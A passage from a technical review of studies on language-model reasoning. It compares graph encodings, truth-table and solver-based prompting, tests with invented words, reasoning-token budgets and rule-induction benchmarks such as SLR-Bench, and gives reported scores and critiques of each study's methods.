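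Herbst and colleagues suggest that matrices suit counting tasks badly and fill the prompt with distracting tokens. A graph with 20 points and 25 links takes 50 numbers to write as a list of pairs and 400 as a matrix, and the gap widens as graphs grow. How well a matrix suits counting depends on what the model has to count. It can count one point's links by reading one row, which GPT-4 Turbo did almost perfectly, but to count all the links it has to add up the whole matrix and, if links have no direction, halve the total.

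A matrix was also out of distribution for the G1 models, because their training data presented graphs as lists of links. G1 was the most sensitive of the models to changes in how a graph was organised. Training on one format made it better at graph problems but also more dependent on that format. One task involved matching two groups of points. These groups always had consecutive numbers in the training set, and G1's accuracy dropped when the researchers renumbered the points.

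Grouping links by point may be a better compromise than a full matrix. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) found that grouping generally reduced errors in estimating a graph's properties compared with an ungrouped list, although Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with the ungrouped list under one prompting method.

### Adding derived sentences to the prompt

*Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original text of a problem and adds information derived from logical formulas. A language model first picks out the conditional statements in the problem and turns them into formulas. A Python program then derives new formulas, and the language model translates those into English and adds them to the prompt.

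In their example, someone without keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and someone who can't use a computer can't write essays with a word processor. Together, these imply that someone without keyboarding skills can't write essays with a word processor. Swapping and negating the two halves (contraposition) gives "if you can write your essays with a word processor, you have keyboarding skills". The program adds that sentence to the prompt and keeps the original text in case the formulas omit something.

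The researchers tested this on five sets of logic questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The table averages their reported gains across the five sets.

| Prompt to which they added derived sentences | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | +6.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Chain-of-thought | +1.6 points | +0.5 points |

Much of the benefit disappeared when the model was already writing steps, and the stronger model gained less with both prompts. Liu and colleagues count improvements in 37 of 40 comparisons, but two of those are ties. One of their headline results, a gain of 4.35 points over chain-of-thought on law-school and business-school admission questions, amounts to two more correct answers out of 46.

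None of the tests was designed to be out of distribution. The prompts contained no exemplars for a test to differ from, and the researchers used standard test sets without comparing problem sizes. The method is also of little use for reasoning about family relations, because its formulas treat "P1 is P2's mother" as a single indivisible statement. Its three rules (double negation, contraposition and chaining) therefore can't be used to infer that a mother's brother is an uncle. That inference requires a logic with predicates and variables, like the one used in the HasSister rule.

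### Assuming the conclusion true, then false

A prompt can also ask for a small part of a truth table. In *Hypothesis Testing Prompting Improves Deductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used a worked example showing how to assume the conclusion is true and look for support, then assume it is false and do the same. If neither assumption can be confirmed, the answer is "unknown". They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on two sets of problems consisting of short facts and rules.

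The two sets treat missing information differently. RuleTaker is closed-world, so anything that can't be proved counts as false, while the version of ProofWriter they used distinguishes "false" from "unknown". On RuleTaker, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did well on short problems, and checking both assumptions beat it only on longer ones. On ProofWriter, checking both was better at every length, by more than 4 points, and accuracy on problems whose answer is "unknown" rose from about 0.30 to 0.65.

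We would expect this pattern if considering cases helps mainly when the facts leave some truth values unknown. Nothing is unknown in the family problems, so they resemble RuleTaker more than ProofWriter.

The researchers also had five students check the reasoning behind correct answers in a sample of 100 of the longest ProofWriter problems. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting produced a sound proof in only 26% of the cases checked, while the new prompt mostly produced sound ones. A model that reaches a right answer through an unsound proof is less likely to stay right when the problem changes, but the researchers didn't test that. They grouped problems by the number of steps required, up to five, and didn't design any group to fall outside the exemplar's range.

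### Truth tables written by the model

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, trained models to solve problems in three formats: English steps, unexecuted Python code, and truth tables. In the truth-table format, the model names the relevant statements, rules out combinations of truth values that break a premise, and checks whether the conclusion holds in the rest. It writes only a partial table because a full one would soon become too long.

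The study trained three small open models, each on its own correct solutions to about 1,000 problems per dataset. The datasets were ProofWriter and FOLIO, which has 203 test problems written by people in more natural English than ProofWriter's. The table compares two of the formats.

| Model | FOLIO, English steps | FOLIO, truth tables | ProofWriter, English steps | ProofWriter, truth tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
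| Gemma-2-2B, before training | 42.4% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 61.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 69.5% | 63.6% | 61.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 76.9% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 71.9% | 69.0% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 75.9% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 64.3% |

English steps did better in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. Training narrowed the average gap only from 5.0 to 3.8 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to fully explain it.

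Zheng and colleagues argue for using the formats together because the model fails on different problems with each. In about two thirds of the errors in English steps, the model either overlooked one branch of an "either/or" or treated "if A then B" as also meaning "if B then A". Truth tables should prevent both errors. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 13 of the FOLIO problems only with a truth table, and 12 of those involved an "or", contraposition or both. But it also solved 8 problems only with English steps and 6 only with code. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since the models generate answers with some randomness.

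A majority vote among the three formats raised Gemma-2-9B's score on FOLIO from 76.9% to 78.9%, or about four more problems. But voting can help even when all the answers use the same format. Before training, a vote among three answers with English steps raised the same model's score from 69.5% to 72.9%.

One of the paper's sample outputs shows why the tables don't prevent more errors. The question is whether Bonnie, who belongs to a school club, often performs in talent shows. One premise is that members who often perform are very engaged with school events. The model copies this as "if Bonnie is engaged, she is a student". Later it concludes from the premise that members who chaperone dances are not students that Bonnie must be a student if she isn't a chaperone. This conclusion doesn't follow, and the mistake is closely related to the second of the two errors that the format should prevent.

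The model still gives the right answer, "uncertain", and lists the correct number of surviving cases, two, but the premises as it copied them leave five. With five statements about Bonnie, a complete table has 32 rows, and a program that checked each row would have found all the survivors. The model instead reaches its two rows through ordinary reasoning steps and writes the table at the end, so the table is no more reliable than those steps.

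Both test sets came from the same sources as the training problems, and the researchers report no test designed to be out of distribution. They do break the results down by difficulty. On FOLIO problems that take five to eight steps, the vote scored 73.0%, about 9 points above the average of the three formats. On easier problems it did slightly worse than a single format.

### Handing the formulas to a solver

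A solver removes this weakness, because the language model only has to translate the problem into formulas. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, one such system beat chain-of-thought prompting on ProofWriter by a reported 11.6 points. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with four models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had one attempt, with no voting or corrections.

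The solver's advantage had almost disappeared. Using one changed average accuracy across three standard benchmarks by between −0.25 and +0.63 points, depending on the model. On one benchmark, all four models scored 100% with or without it. These problems need at most about five steps of deduction, and current models rarely make a mistake in so few steps.

Wang and colleagues then generated harder problems that take up to 17 steps. Each problem asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The paper doesn't name the model used in this test, although its error analysis uses GPT-5's answers. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, leave out problems whose correct answer is "uncertain".

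| Steps needed | Chain-of-thought, all problems | Solver, all problems | Chain-of-thought, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67.2% | 74.7% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36.5% | 57.5% |

The two methods do about equally well on problems of up to five steps, but the solver is 14 points ahead on the longest ones. The figures imply 300 problems per row, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

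The overall scores also make both methods look better on long problems than they are. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model got 94% of the "uncertain" problems right even at 14 to 17 steps, but succeeded only 36.5% of the time when there was a proof or disproof to find. A model that fails to find a proof and answers "uncertain" gets the "uncertain" problems right by default. In 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the opposite weakness and rarely identified an answer as unknown when it was.

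The solver's accuracy fell too, because of errors in translation rather than deduction, where the solver doesn't make mistakes. A longer problem has more statements to turn into formulas, and if the model gives the same property two different names, the solver can't connect the statements that mention it. Weaker models can fail at translation almost completely. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with written steps and 45.0% with a solver. When Liu and colleagues ran an earlier solver system on FOLIO with GPT-4, it scored 55.6%, compared with 83.0% for asking the question directly. In the failure they illustrate, the translation left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, which a reader would take for granted.

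This experiment is the closest of the four to an out-of-distribution test, because its problems require combining many more steps than those in the public benchmarks. However, the models' training data may have included problems this long, and the chain-of-thought prompts had no exemplars to compare the test problems with.

The researchers caution that their problems may favour the solver, since a program built each one from formulas before a language model put it into English. They treat the solver's lead as an upper bound. However, they also discarded any problem on which a language model, reading only the English version, disagreed with the solver. This check would tend to work against the solver by removing problems that are hard to solve in words.

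None of these studies gave a solver the family or graph problems. The facts in those problems come in one fixed form, such as "P1 is P2's mother", so translating them for the solver should be much easier than translating a story about a baker. Most of the remaining risk would be in misstating the rule for "uncle", as Li and colleagues do in their paper.

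## Whether the gain depends on familiar words

A model that can work out who someone's aunt is should be able to do so even if the problem uses "nuk" to mean "parent". The three views predict different results. If written steps only imitate solutions in the training data, they should help little with an invented word. If the steps carry over to new problems, the model needs only one more step, to look up what "nuk" means. If ordinary language causes the trouble, an invented word with an exact definition should not reduce accuracy.

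### The same families in two vocabularies

Pashby tested this in September 2026 with the 500 paired kinship problems. In one pair, the ordinary version states that Adam and Kevin are married, that Iris is Kevin's parent and that Adam is male, and asks how Adam is related to Iris. The other version defines "fep" as marriage and "wug" as parenthood, then gives fep(Adam, Kevin) and wug(Iris, Kevin). The answer to both is "son-in-law". In the earlier example of Julia, Ben and Eric, "wug" meant sibling, so a model has to read each problem's definitions.

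All four models in the study got the ordinary version of this problem right and the nonsense version wrong. Three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and one answered "brother-in-law". The table shows the results for all 500 pairs when the models answered without showing any steps.

| Model | Ordinary words | Nonsense words | Gap in points | Families right only in ordinary words | Families right only in nonsense words |
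|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 | 203 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 | 135 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 | 32 | 5 |

McNemar's test uses the last two columns and ignores the families a model got right in both versions or wrong in both. If wording made no difference, each remaining family would be equally likely to fall in either column. Qwen3.8-Max has 37 such families, and 32 favour ordinary words. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in a million, and the other three splits are even less likely.

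Most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap comes from the 66 families with great-aunts or great-uncles. Its gap is 31.8 points on those families and 1.4 points on the other 434, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The other three models still have gaps of 9 to 42 points when those 66 families are excluded.

Answer format explains part of the largest gap in the table. Pashby accepted only 15 relation names, and Qwen3.8-27B gave one of them for 394 families in ordinary words but only 253 in nonsense words. Many of its other answers were family words outside the list, such as "sister" or "grandchild". Among acceptable answers, its accuracy was 82.0% in ordinary words and 57.3% in nonsense words, still a gap of 25 points, though the two figures no longer cover the same families. The other three models almost always gave an acceptable answer.

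The nonsense version is longer than the ordinary one, sometimes puts the facts in a different order, and uses notation such as wug(Iris, Kevin) instead of sentences. A third version with parent(Iris, Kevin) would have separated the effect of the invented words from that of the notation.

### With room for 512 tokens of reasoning

Pashby then let the models reason before answering and varied the reasoning budget from 32 to 512 tokens. The table compares the 512-token budget with no separate reasoning. The scores without separate reasoning are calculated from the published gains. For Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, they are higher than in the first table because these runs allowed longer answers, and about 40% of the answers ran to several lines.

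| Model | Ordinary words, no budget → 512 tokens | Nonsense words, no budget → 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2% → 83.6% | 39.8% → 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 97.8% → 99.8% | 82.4% → 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% → 99.6% | 86.2% → 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% → 96.8% | 93.0% → 95.4% |

The gap nearly disappeared in the three smaller models because their scores on nonsense words rose. The two Gemma models had almost no room to improve on ordinary words, so Qwen3.8-27B is the fairest comparison. Reasoning removed about 41% of its errors on ordinary words and 75% on nonsense words. Each score comes from a single run with some randomness in the answers, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a 45-point gain across 500 families is far too large to be noise.

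### Why 32 tokens can be worse than none

With a budget of only 32 reasoning tokens, all four models did worse on nonsense words than they did with no separate reasoning. Gemma 4 26B did even worse with 64 tokens.

The drop in Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B may be partly because the runs without a budget left room for working in the answer itself, so a limit of 32 tokens could have given them less space for steps. This can't explain the drop in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-Max, whose answers without a budget were all a single line.

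Another likely reason is that the reasoning stopped halfway. Thirty-two tokens are roughly 20 to 25 words. In the son-in-law problem, a model could use them all to write that "fep" means married, so Adam and Kevin are married, and that "wug" means parent. If it has to answer at that point, it has translated the facts but not combined them, and it may answer "husband" because the last complete fact it wrote is the marriage.

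Research on mathematics shows how costly an unfinished chain can be. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B school maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. It scored 93.1% with its reasoning mode off and 56.9% with it on. The reasoning finished within the limit on 37.4% of the problems, and 99.0% of those answers were right, compared with 31.8% of the rest:

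accuracy = 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% ≈ 56.9%.

Easier problems presumably need less reasoning, so some of the difference between 99.0% and 31.8% reflects the problems' difficulty. Answers with reasoning mode off also averaged 152 tokens, enough for a brief worked solution, so the comparison is more between long and short steps than between steps and none. Reasoning mode caught up only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens.

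Cutting a chain of thought short may also mislead the model. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used on maths problems. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with step-by-step reasoning and 53% when told to answer without it. They suggest that the model is cut off before it draws a conclusion from its premises, and then guesses one that contradicts them. The damage varies greatly between models, as Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

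Unfinished reasoning can still be useful, however, if the model has room to complete it. On harder maths problems, Nie and colleagues passed the cut-off text to a separate answering step with its own token limit. With 2,048 tokens for reasoning, this method scored 12.2 points higher than a similar system whose reasoning and answer shared one limit.

### Listing the allowed answers

The gap can also shrink without a reasoning budget. In a follow-up, Pashby added irrelevant relatives to the 500 families and changed how two of the models had to answer. The models either named the relation freely, chose from a list of the 15 allowed names, or gave a letter that stood for one of those names.

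| Form of answer | Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary words | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary words | Qwen3.8-27B, nonsense words | Gemma 4 31B, nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 61.2% | 92.0% | 49.6% | 56.4% |
| From a list | 78.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| Letter | 87.2% | 99.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% |

Printing the list cut Gemma 4 31B's gap from 35.6 points to 4.0. It reversed Qwen3.8-27B's gap, from 11.6 points in favour of ordinary words to 9.8 in favour of nonsense words. With letters, each model's scores on the two versions were within 2 points of each other.

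The list raised Gemma 4 31B's score on nonsense words by 35 points, even though it contains no information about the family or what "wug" means. Much of the original failure therefore can't have come from an inability to combine the relations. The list may have helped by showing that the answer should be a word like "son-in-law", and it also ruled out answers that the scoring would reject. Some of the gain could still come from written steps, since a model can write out its reasoning in its answer even when the reasoning channel is off.

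### Translating back into English

In all of these problems, the invented words name only the basic relations. The question is in English and so is the answer, apart from the letter codes. Once a model has translated "wug" as "parent", it can use what it has learned about sons-in-law. Pashby tried telling models not to translate the nonsense words into familiar ones, but they did so anyway.

The steps probably worked by turning a strange problem into a familiar one, which is consistent with the view that steps help only near the training data. But if "near the training data" includes every problem that a model can translate into familiar terms, that view no longer predicts failure on new wording. The results fit more easily with the view that steps carry over when each step is familiar and the written record is complete, as Liang and colleagues' theorem requires. Looking up a definition is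 a familiar step, and 512 tokens are enough to record the result.

All four models did worse with defined predicates than with ordinary sentences when they answered directly, so the experiment does not support the idea that exact notation helps by itself. GPT-4 Turbo similarly did worse on family trees when Li and colleagues gave it matrices.

### Relations called r1 and r2

In an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 about 35 facts about a family, rules for 28 further relations, and a statement to judge true or false. One version used the relations' usual names. The other replaced them all with symbols such as "r1" and "r2", even in the statement to be judged, so the models had no English names to translate back into. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.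 Guessing would score about 50%.

| Prompt | Usual names | Symbols | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.2% | 68.8% | 10.4 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.2% | 71.1% | 15.1 |
| Worked examples with steps | 91.1% | 67.6% | 23.5 |

Here written steps widened the gap, whereas in the 2026 study they narrowed it. GPT-4 was a much weaker model than those in the newer study, and the task was harder. To check a statement about r17, a model has to find the rule for r17 and follow it through other symbols. With the usual names, GPT-4 hardly needed the rules. In a related test, it scored 90.0% with the rules and 90.4% without them, so it was relying on what it already knew about families.

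The worked examples may have been part of the problem, because some may have contained bad reasoning. Tang and colleagues had a model write the explanations in them by thinking step by step, a method that gave GPT-4 the right answer only 71% of the time with symbols.

They also swapped the names, so that "mother" became "sister" and "parent" became "brother". They conclude that swapped names are even worse than meaningless symbols. On this task that was true of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 did better with swapped names (73.4%) than with symbols (67.6%).

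Models trained to reason can handle new names for relations much better, including the names they must give as answers. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on relations between regions and between periods of time. A typical question gives the relation of x to y and of y to z and asks which relations are possible between x and z. The prompt described each relation and named it with a symbol, an ordinary word or an invented word, and the type of name usually made little difference to accuracy. On one set of eight relations between regions, o1 still scored 80% when the researchers attached the familiar names to the wrong descriptions. It scored 81% with no descriptions, so it must have already learned this material well, and the test doesn't show how accurate it would be on unfamiliar relations.

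Misleading words can still lower accuracy more than meaningless ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, with other words replacing the usual names for actions and conditions. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the words, and was lowest with words that suggested a different but coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. With random strings of letters, the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other names.

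### Familiar words in awkward sentences

A problem can also be unfamiliar even when all its words are ordinary. The mildest change is to replace "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made such changes to descriptions of queues of 4 to 1,024 people and asked whether one person was in front of another. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, where almost all of its answers were right.

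Reasoning has not fixed the problem for more complicated sentences. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (October 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues rewrote the rules in logic problems without changing what follows from them. For example, "if Alex is a cat or a dog, Alex is warm-blooded" would become "it is not the case that Alex is a cat or a dog, or Alex is warm-blooded". They prompted o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B to think step by step. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 points more than when the models answered the original problems again.

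Explaining the rules of equivalence in the prompt hardly helped. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

Some of the rewritten sentences are ambiguous. In the example about Alex, a reader could take "it is not the case that" to apply only to "Alex is a cat", which gives a different rule. Liu and colleagues argue that the rewritten problems aren't simply harder, because between two rewritten versions, o3's answers changed from right to wrong (12.5%) about as often as from wrong to right (10.8%). But the rates would also be similar if both versions were equally confusing. The study shows that writing out steps doesn't make a model robust to this kind of rewording, but it doesn't establish how many of the errors come from ambiguous sentences.

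In a further test relevant to truth-value prompting, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on similar problems and then gave it a decision diagram for each problem, which is a compressed truth table that checks one fact at a time and ends in "true" or "false". Adding the diagram to the prompt as text barely changed accuracy on the rewritten problems, from 63.5% to 63.9%, and the share of answers that differed from those to the original problems rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. The diagram helped more when a separate network encoded it and fed it directly into the model's layers, which raised accuracy to 65.1% and reduced the share of changed answers to 15.8%.

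### Invented words without definitions

Pashby always told the models what the invented words meant. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) replaced direction words such as "left" and "above" with nonsense words and gave no definitions. The prompt showed five example stories, once in nonsense and once in English, and stated that the two versions were equivalent, so a model could work out what each nonsense word meant by comparing them.

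On one-step problems, the easiest, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 37% in nonsense words. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 99% to 51% on these problems and from 83% to 38% on two-step problems. Guessing among the eight directions would score 12.5%, so o4-mini had learned something from the examples. But its training in written reasoning didn't make up for the missing definitions, even when the answer depended on a single sentence.

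## Whether the model must find the rule or only apply it

When the nonsense words were undefined, o4-mini had to work out what each one meant before using it. The 2024 test on families and graphs doesn't separate finding a rule from applying it. Li and colleagues present the test as inductive logic programming, where the task is to find the rule, but their sentence prompts name relations that GPT-4 already knew.

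### What each system was told

The DLM received only matrices and the correct values of the target, without relation names. It therefore had to find the rule, although its built-in logical units helped. The language models received sentences that name every relation. The printed prompt calls the target "a new relation sister", but a language model would already know the word "sister".

| System and prompt | Names of basic relations | Name of target | Solved examples |
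|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | No | No | Ten, used to train the network |
| Language model, standard | Yes | Yes | Ten |
| Language model, chain-of-thought | Yes | Yes | One, with steps that follow the rule |
| Language model, truth-value | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear |

The chain-of-thought exemplar does more than name the relation. Its steps are the HasSister rule with specific people filled in. If the relation were unfamiliar, an exemplar like this would give the model most of the rule it was supposed to find.

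GPT-4 answered the question about uncles incorrectly even though it had generated the right rule, that an uncle "is a brother to one of the parents". It then misidentified P8's sex, so it applied the rule to the wrong facts.

The paper therefore compares a network that had to find and apply each rule with language models that mostly had to apply rules they already had. The language models had the easier task and still did worse on average, which counts against them. But their scores are very weak evidence of whether they could have found the rules.

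### Hiding the name

An experiment could separate the two jobs by asking about the same families in three ways.

| What the prompt gives for the target | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| The word "sister" | Recall a familiar rule and apply it |
| The symbol "r4" and its definition | Read a rule and apply it |
| The symbol "r4" and solved examples | Find a rule and apply it |

If a model did well when given the definition but badly when given the examples, its difficulty would be finding the rule. Running each version with and without written steps would show whether the steps help the model find the rule or apply it.

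In the symbol experiment described earlier, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules in the prompt, so its errors were errors in applying them. One of these rules defines r4: r3(B, A), r3(B, C) and r2(A) imply r4(A, C). Here r3 means "is a parent of" and r2 specifies A's sex, so r4 means "is a sister of" or "is a brother of". Pashby's nonsense words also came with definitions.

The third version is also imperfect. A model that sees "mother" and "daughter" in the facts might guess after one or two families that r4 means "sister", because English has few words for relatives. Hiding the basic names as well, or choosing a relation with no English name, would make the test stricter.

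### Three graphs that fit two rules

Even with the name hidden, a model can reason well and still give a wrong answer, because the examples may fit more than one rule, as they did with the family of four. Suppose a prompt shows these three graphs and marks the points for which an unnamed target is true.

| Graph | Links | Marked points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, B–C | B |
| 2 | D–E, E–F, F–D | D, E, F |
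| 3 | G–H, H–I, I–J | H, I |

Every marked point has two links and every unmarked point has one. All ten points therefore fit both "has exactly two links", which is the 2-Outdegree task, and "has at least two links", so the target could be either rule.

In the new graph, point K is linked to L, M and N, and N is also linked to O. K has three links, N has two, and the others have one each. Only N qualifies under the first rule, but both K and N qualify under the second.

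A written chain might begin with graph 1: "B is marked and has more than one link, so the target means having more than one link." The model could then check graphs 2 and 3, find that every point agrees, and answer K and N. If the hidden rule is "exactly two", precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. The counts and checks are all correct, but the rule inferred in the first sentence is wrong, and the later steps only make it look better supported.

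These examples don't contain enough information to settle the matter, however much the model reasons. A fourth graph containing an unmarked point with three links would settle it. If the model still answered K and N after reasoning step by step with that graph, it would have failed to check its guess against the evidence. A model that answers directly can also pick the wrong rule, but it doesn't write the guess down and then continue from it.

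### The same examples, with and without steps

The largest direct comparison is *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 language models on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. In each problem, the model sees a few inputs with their outputs and must produce the output for a new input. The problems include puzzles on coloured grids, functions on lists of numbers and translation into invented languages. Both prompts used the same examples, none with worked steps, so this study avoids the ten-against-one problem in the 2024 test.

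Direct answers beat chain-of-thought by 5.10 percentage points, or 20.42% in relative terms, which implies average scores of about 30% and 25%. ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, two more elaborate ways of reasoning in writing, scored lower still, at about 22% and 20%. On two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples from 3 to 15, the advantage of direct answers grew with the number of examples.

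The researchers first asked whether the reasoning steps lowered accuracy simply by separating the examples from the answer. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. Moving the model's own reasoning ahead of the examples raised accuracy, though not to the level of direct answers. What the models wrote must also have misled them, because on two datasets they did better after filler than after real reasoning, even when the filler was longer.

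They then tested six models on finding and applying rules separately, using two datasets. In one test the model had to state the rule behind the examples, and in the other it had to apply the correct rule after being given it. The models were consistently worse at stating the rule. On MiniSCAN, a small invented-language task, the models succeeded at both stating and applying the rule on only 5.32% of problems, but chain-of-thought prompting gave the right answer on 16.65%. Many right answers must therefore have come from something other than a correctly stated rule.

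Tianshi Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model also picks up the pattern without putting it into words, as it does when it answers directly, and that this often produces a correct answer even when the chain states a wrong rule. Among the problems that chain-of-thought got right, cases with a wrong stated rule and a right direct answer were 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN as cases with a right rule and a wrong direct answer, and 7.5 times as common on the list functions. This evidence is indirect, because the direct answers came from separate runs and don't show what happened inside the chain.

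Models trained to reason did not clearly do better. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.81%, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, averaged 26.46% when it answered directly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the examples and the test used the same rules. The researchers consider most of the datasets fairly far from the models' training data, so the results apply to unfamiliar rules, not to larger problems.

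### Hidden rules in chess and cards

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to read records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and state the rules, some of which were ordinary and others invented. One invented chess rule lets a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the actual one.

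Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules. On the first invented chess rule, models without special training in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The gap can't be attributed to written steps alone, because the two groups contain different models. For example, the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

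The chess records may also have been too short to identify the rules. They typically contain 10 to 12 moves for eight kinds of piece, so each kind moves only once or twice on average, which is compatible with many rules. The paper says every piece appears at least three times, but that would take at least 24 moves unless "appears" only means being on the board.

To explain the failures, Jin and colleagues treat the model's current belief as a point that should move towards the truth. If e is the distance and direction by which the belief misses after each step, then

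e after step k = (1 − γα) × (e after step k − 1) − γε.

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the new step changes the belief. The relevance of the question the model generates for itself is α, which runs from −1 (misleading) to 1 (exactly on target), and ε is random error in answering it. If γ is 0.5 and we ignore the random error, a step with α = 1 halves the miss, and a step with α = 0 leaves it unchanged. A step with α = −0.5 increases the miss by a quarter, so four such steps make it 2.4 times as large. In the graph example, checking E and F after guessing "more than one link" has an α of about 0, because the two rules agree on those points.

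Jin and colleagues also derive a best number of steps, after which the expected error rises again, but this doesn't follow from the equation alone. If γ, α and the amount of noise stay the same, the expected squared error after each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed amount, so it either falls at every step or rises at every step. A best number of steps exists only if later steps are worse than earlier ones.

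The researchers classified the errors of three reasoning models. The most common kind, making up 40% to 61% of errors depending on the game and model, was doing arithmetic on things that aren't numbers, such as card suits. Another 10% to 29% came from drawing a rule from too few examples without checking it, as in the graph example. These counts don't establish that the mistakes came early and spread.

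Accuracy on invented rules rose when the researchers gave the reasoning models a fixed outline (list the objects, propose rules, check them), worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With these changes, the reasoning models did better than the models without reasoning in most games, so the problem was probably how they used their reasoning steps. The worked examples may also have given the models clues about what kind of rule to look for.

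### Rules that a program can check

Results on another benchmark suggest the opposite. In SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*, the model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The word "eastbound" gives no clue to the rule, and a program checks the model's answer by running it on the trains. This task is full inductive logic programming. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at four levels of difficulty.

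| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 94 | 47 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 97 | 71 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini, default effort | 99 | 82 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 99 | 83 | 63 | 38 |
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 |

The three rows for GPT-5-mini are the most informative because the model is the same in all three. With about eleven times as many tokens, it solved 38% of the hard problems instead of 7%.

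Prompting for steps alone did much less. Helff and colleagues measured progress on a scale from 0 to 20, with one point for each fully solved level. Chain-of-thought prompting moved Llama 3.3 70B from 5.6 to 5.9, Llama 3.1 8B from 3.8 to 3.4, and Llama 3.2 3B from 1.0 to 1.8. With 50 test problems per level, the first two changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The train problems may suit written reasoning better than the chess games do. Each problem includes westbound trains, which rule out guesses that are too broad, and a model can test a candidate rule on every train before it answers. The chess records contain only legal moves, so they include no such counterexamples. SLR-Bench is also more lenient because it accepts any rule that separates the given trains, so both rules in the graph example would pass.

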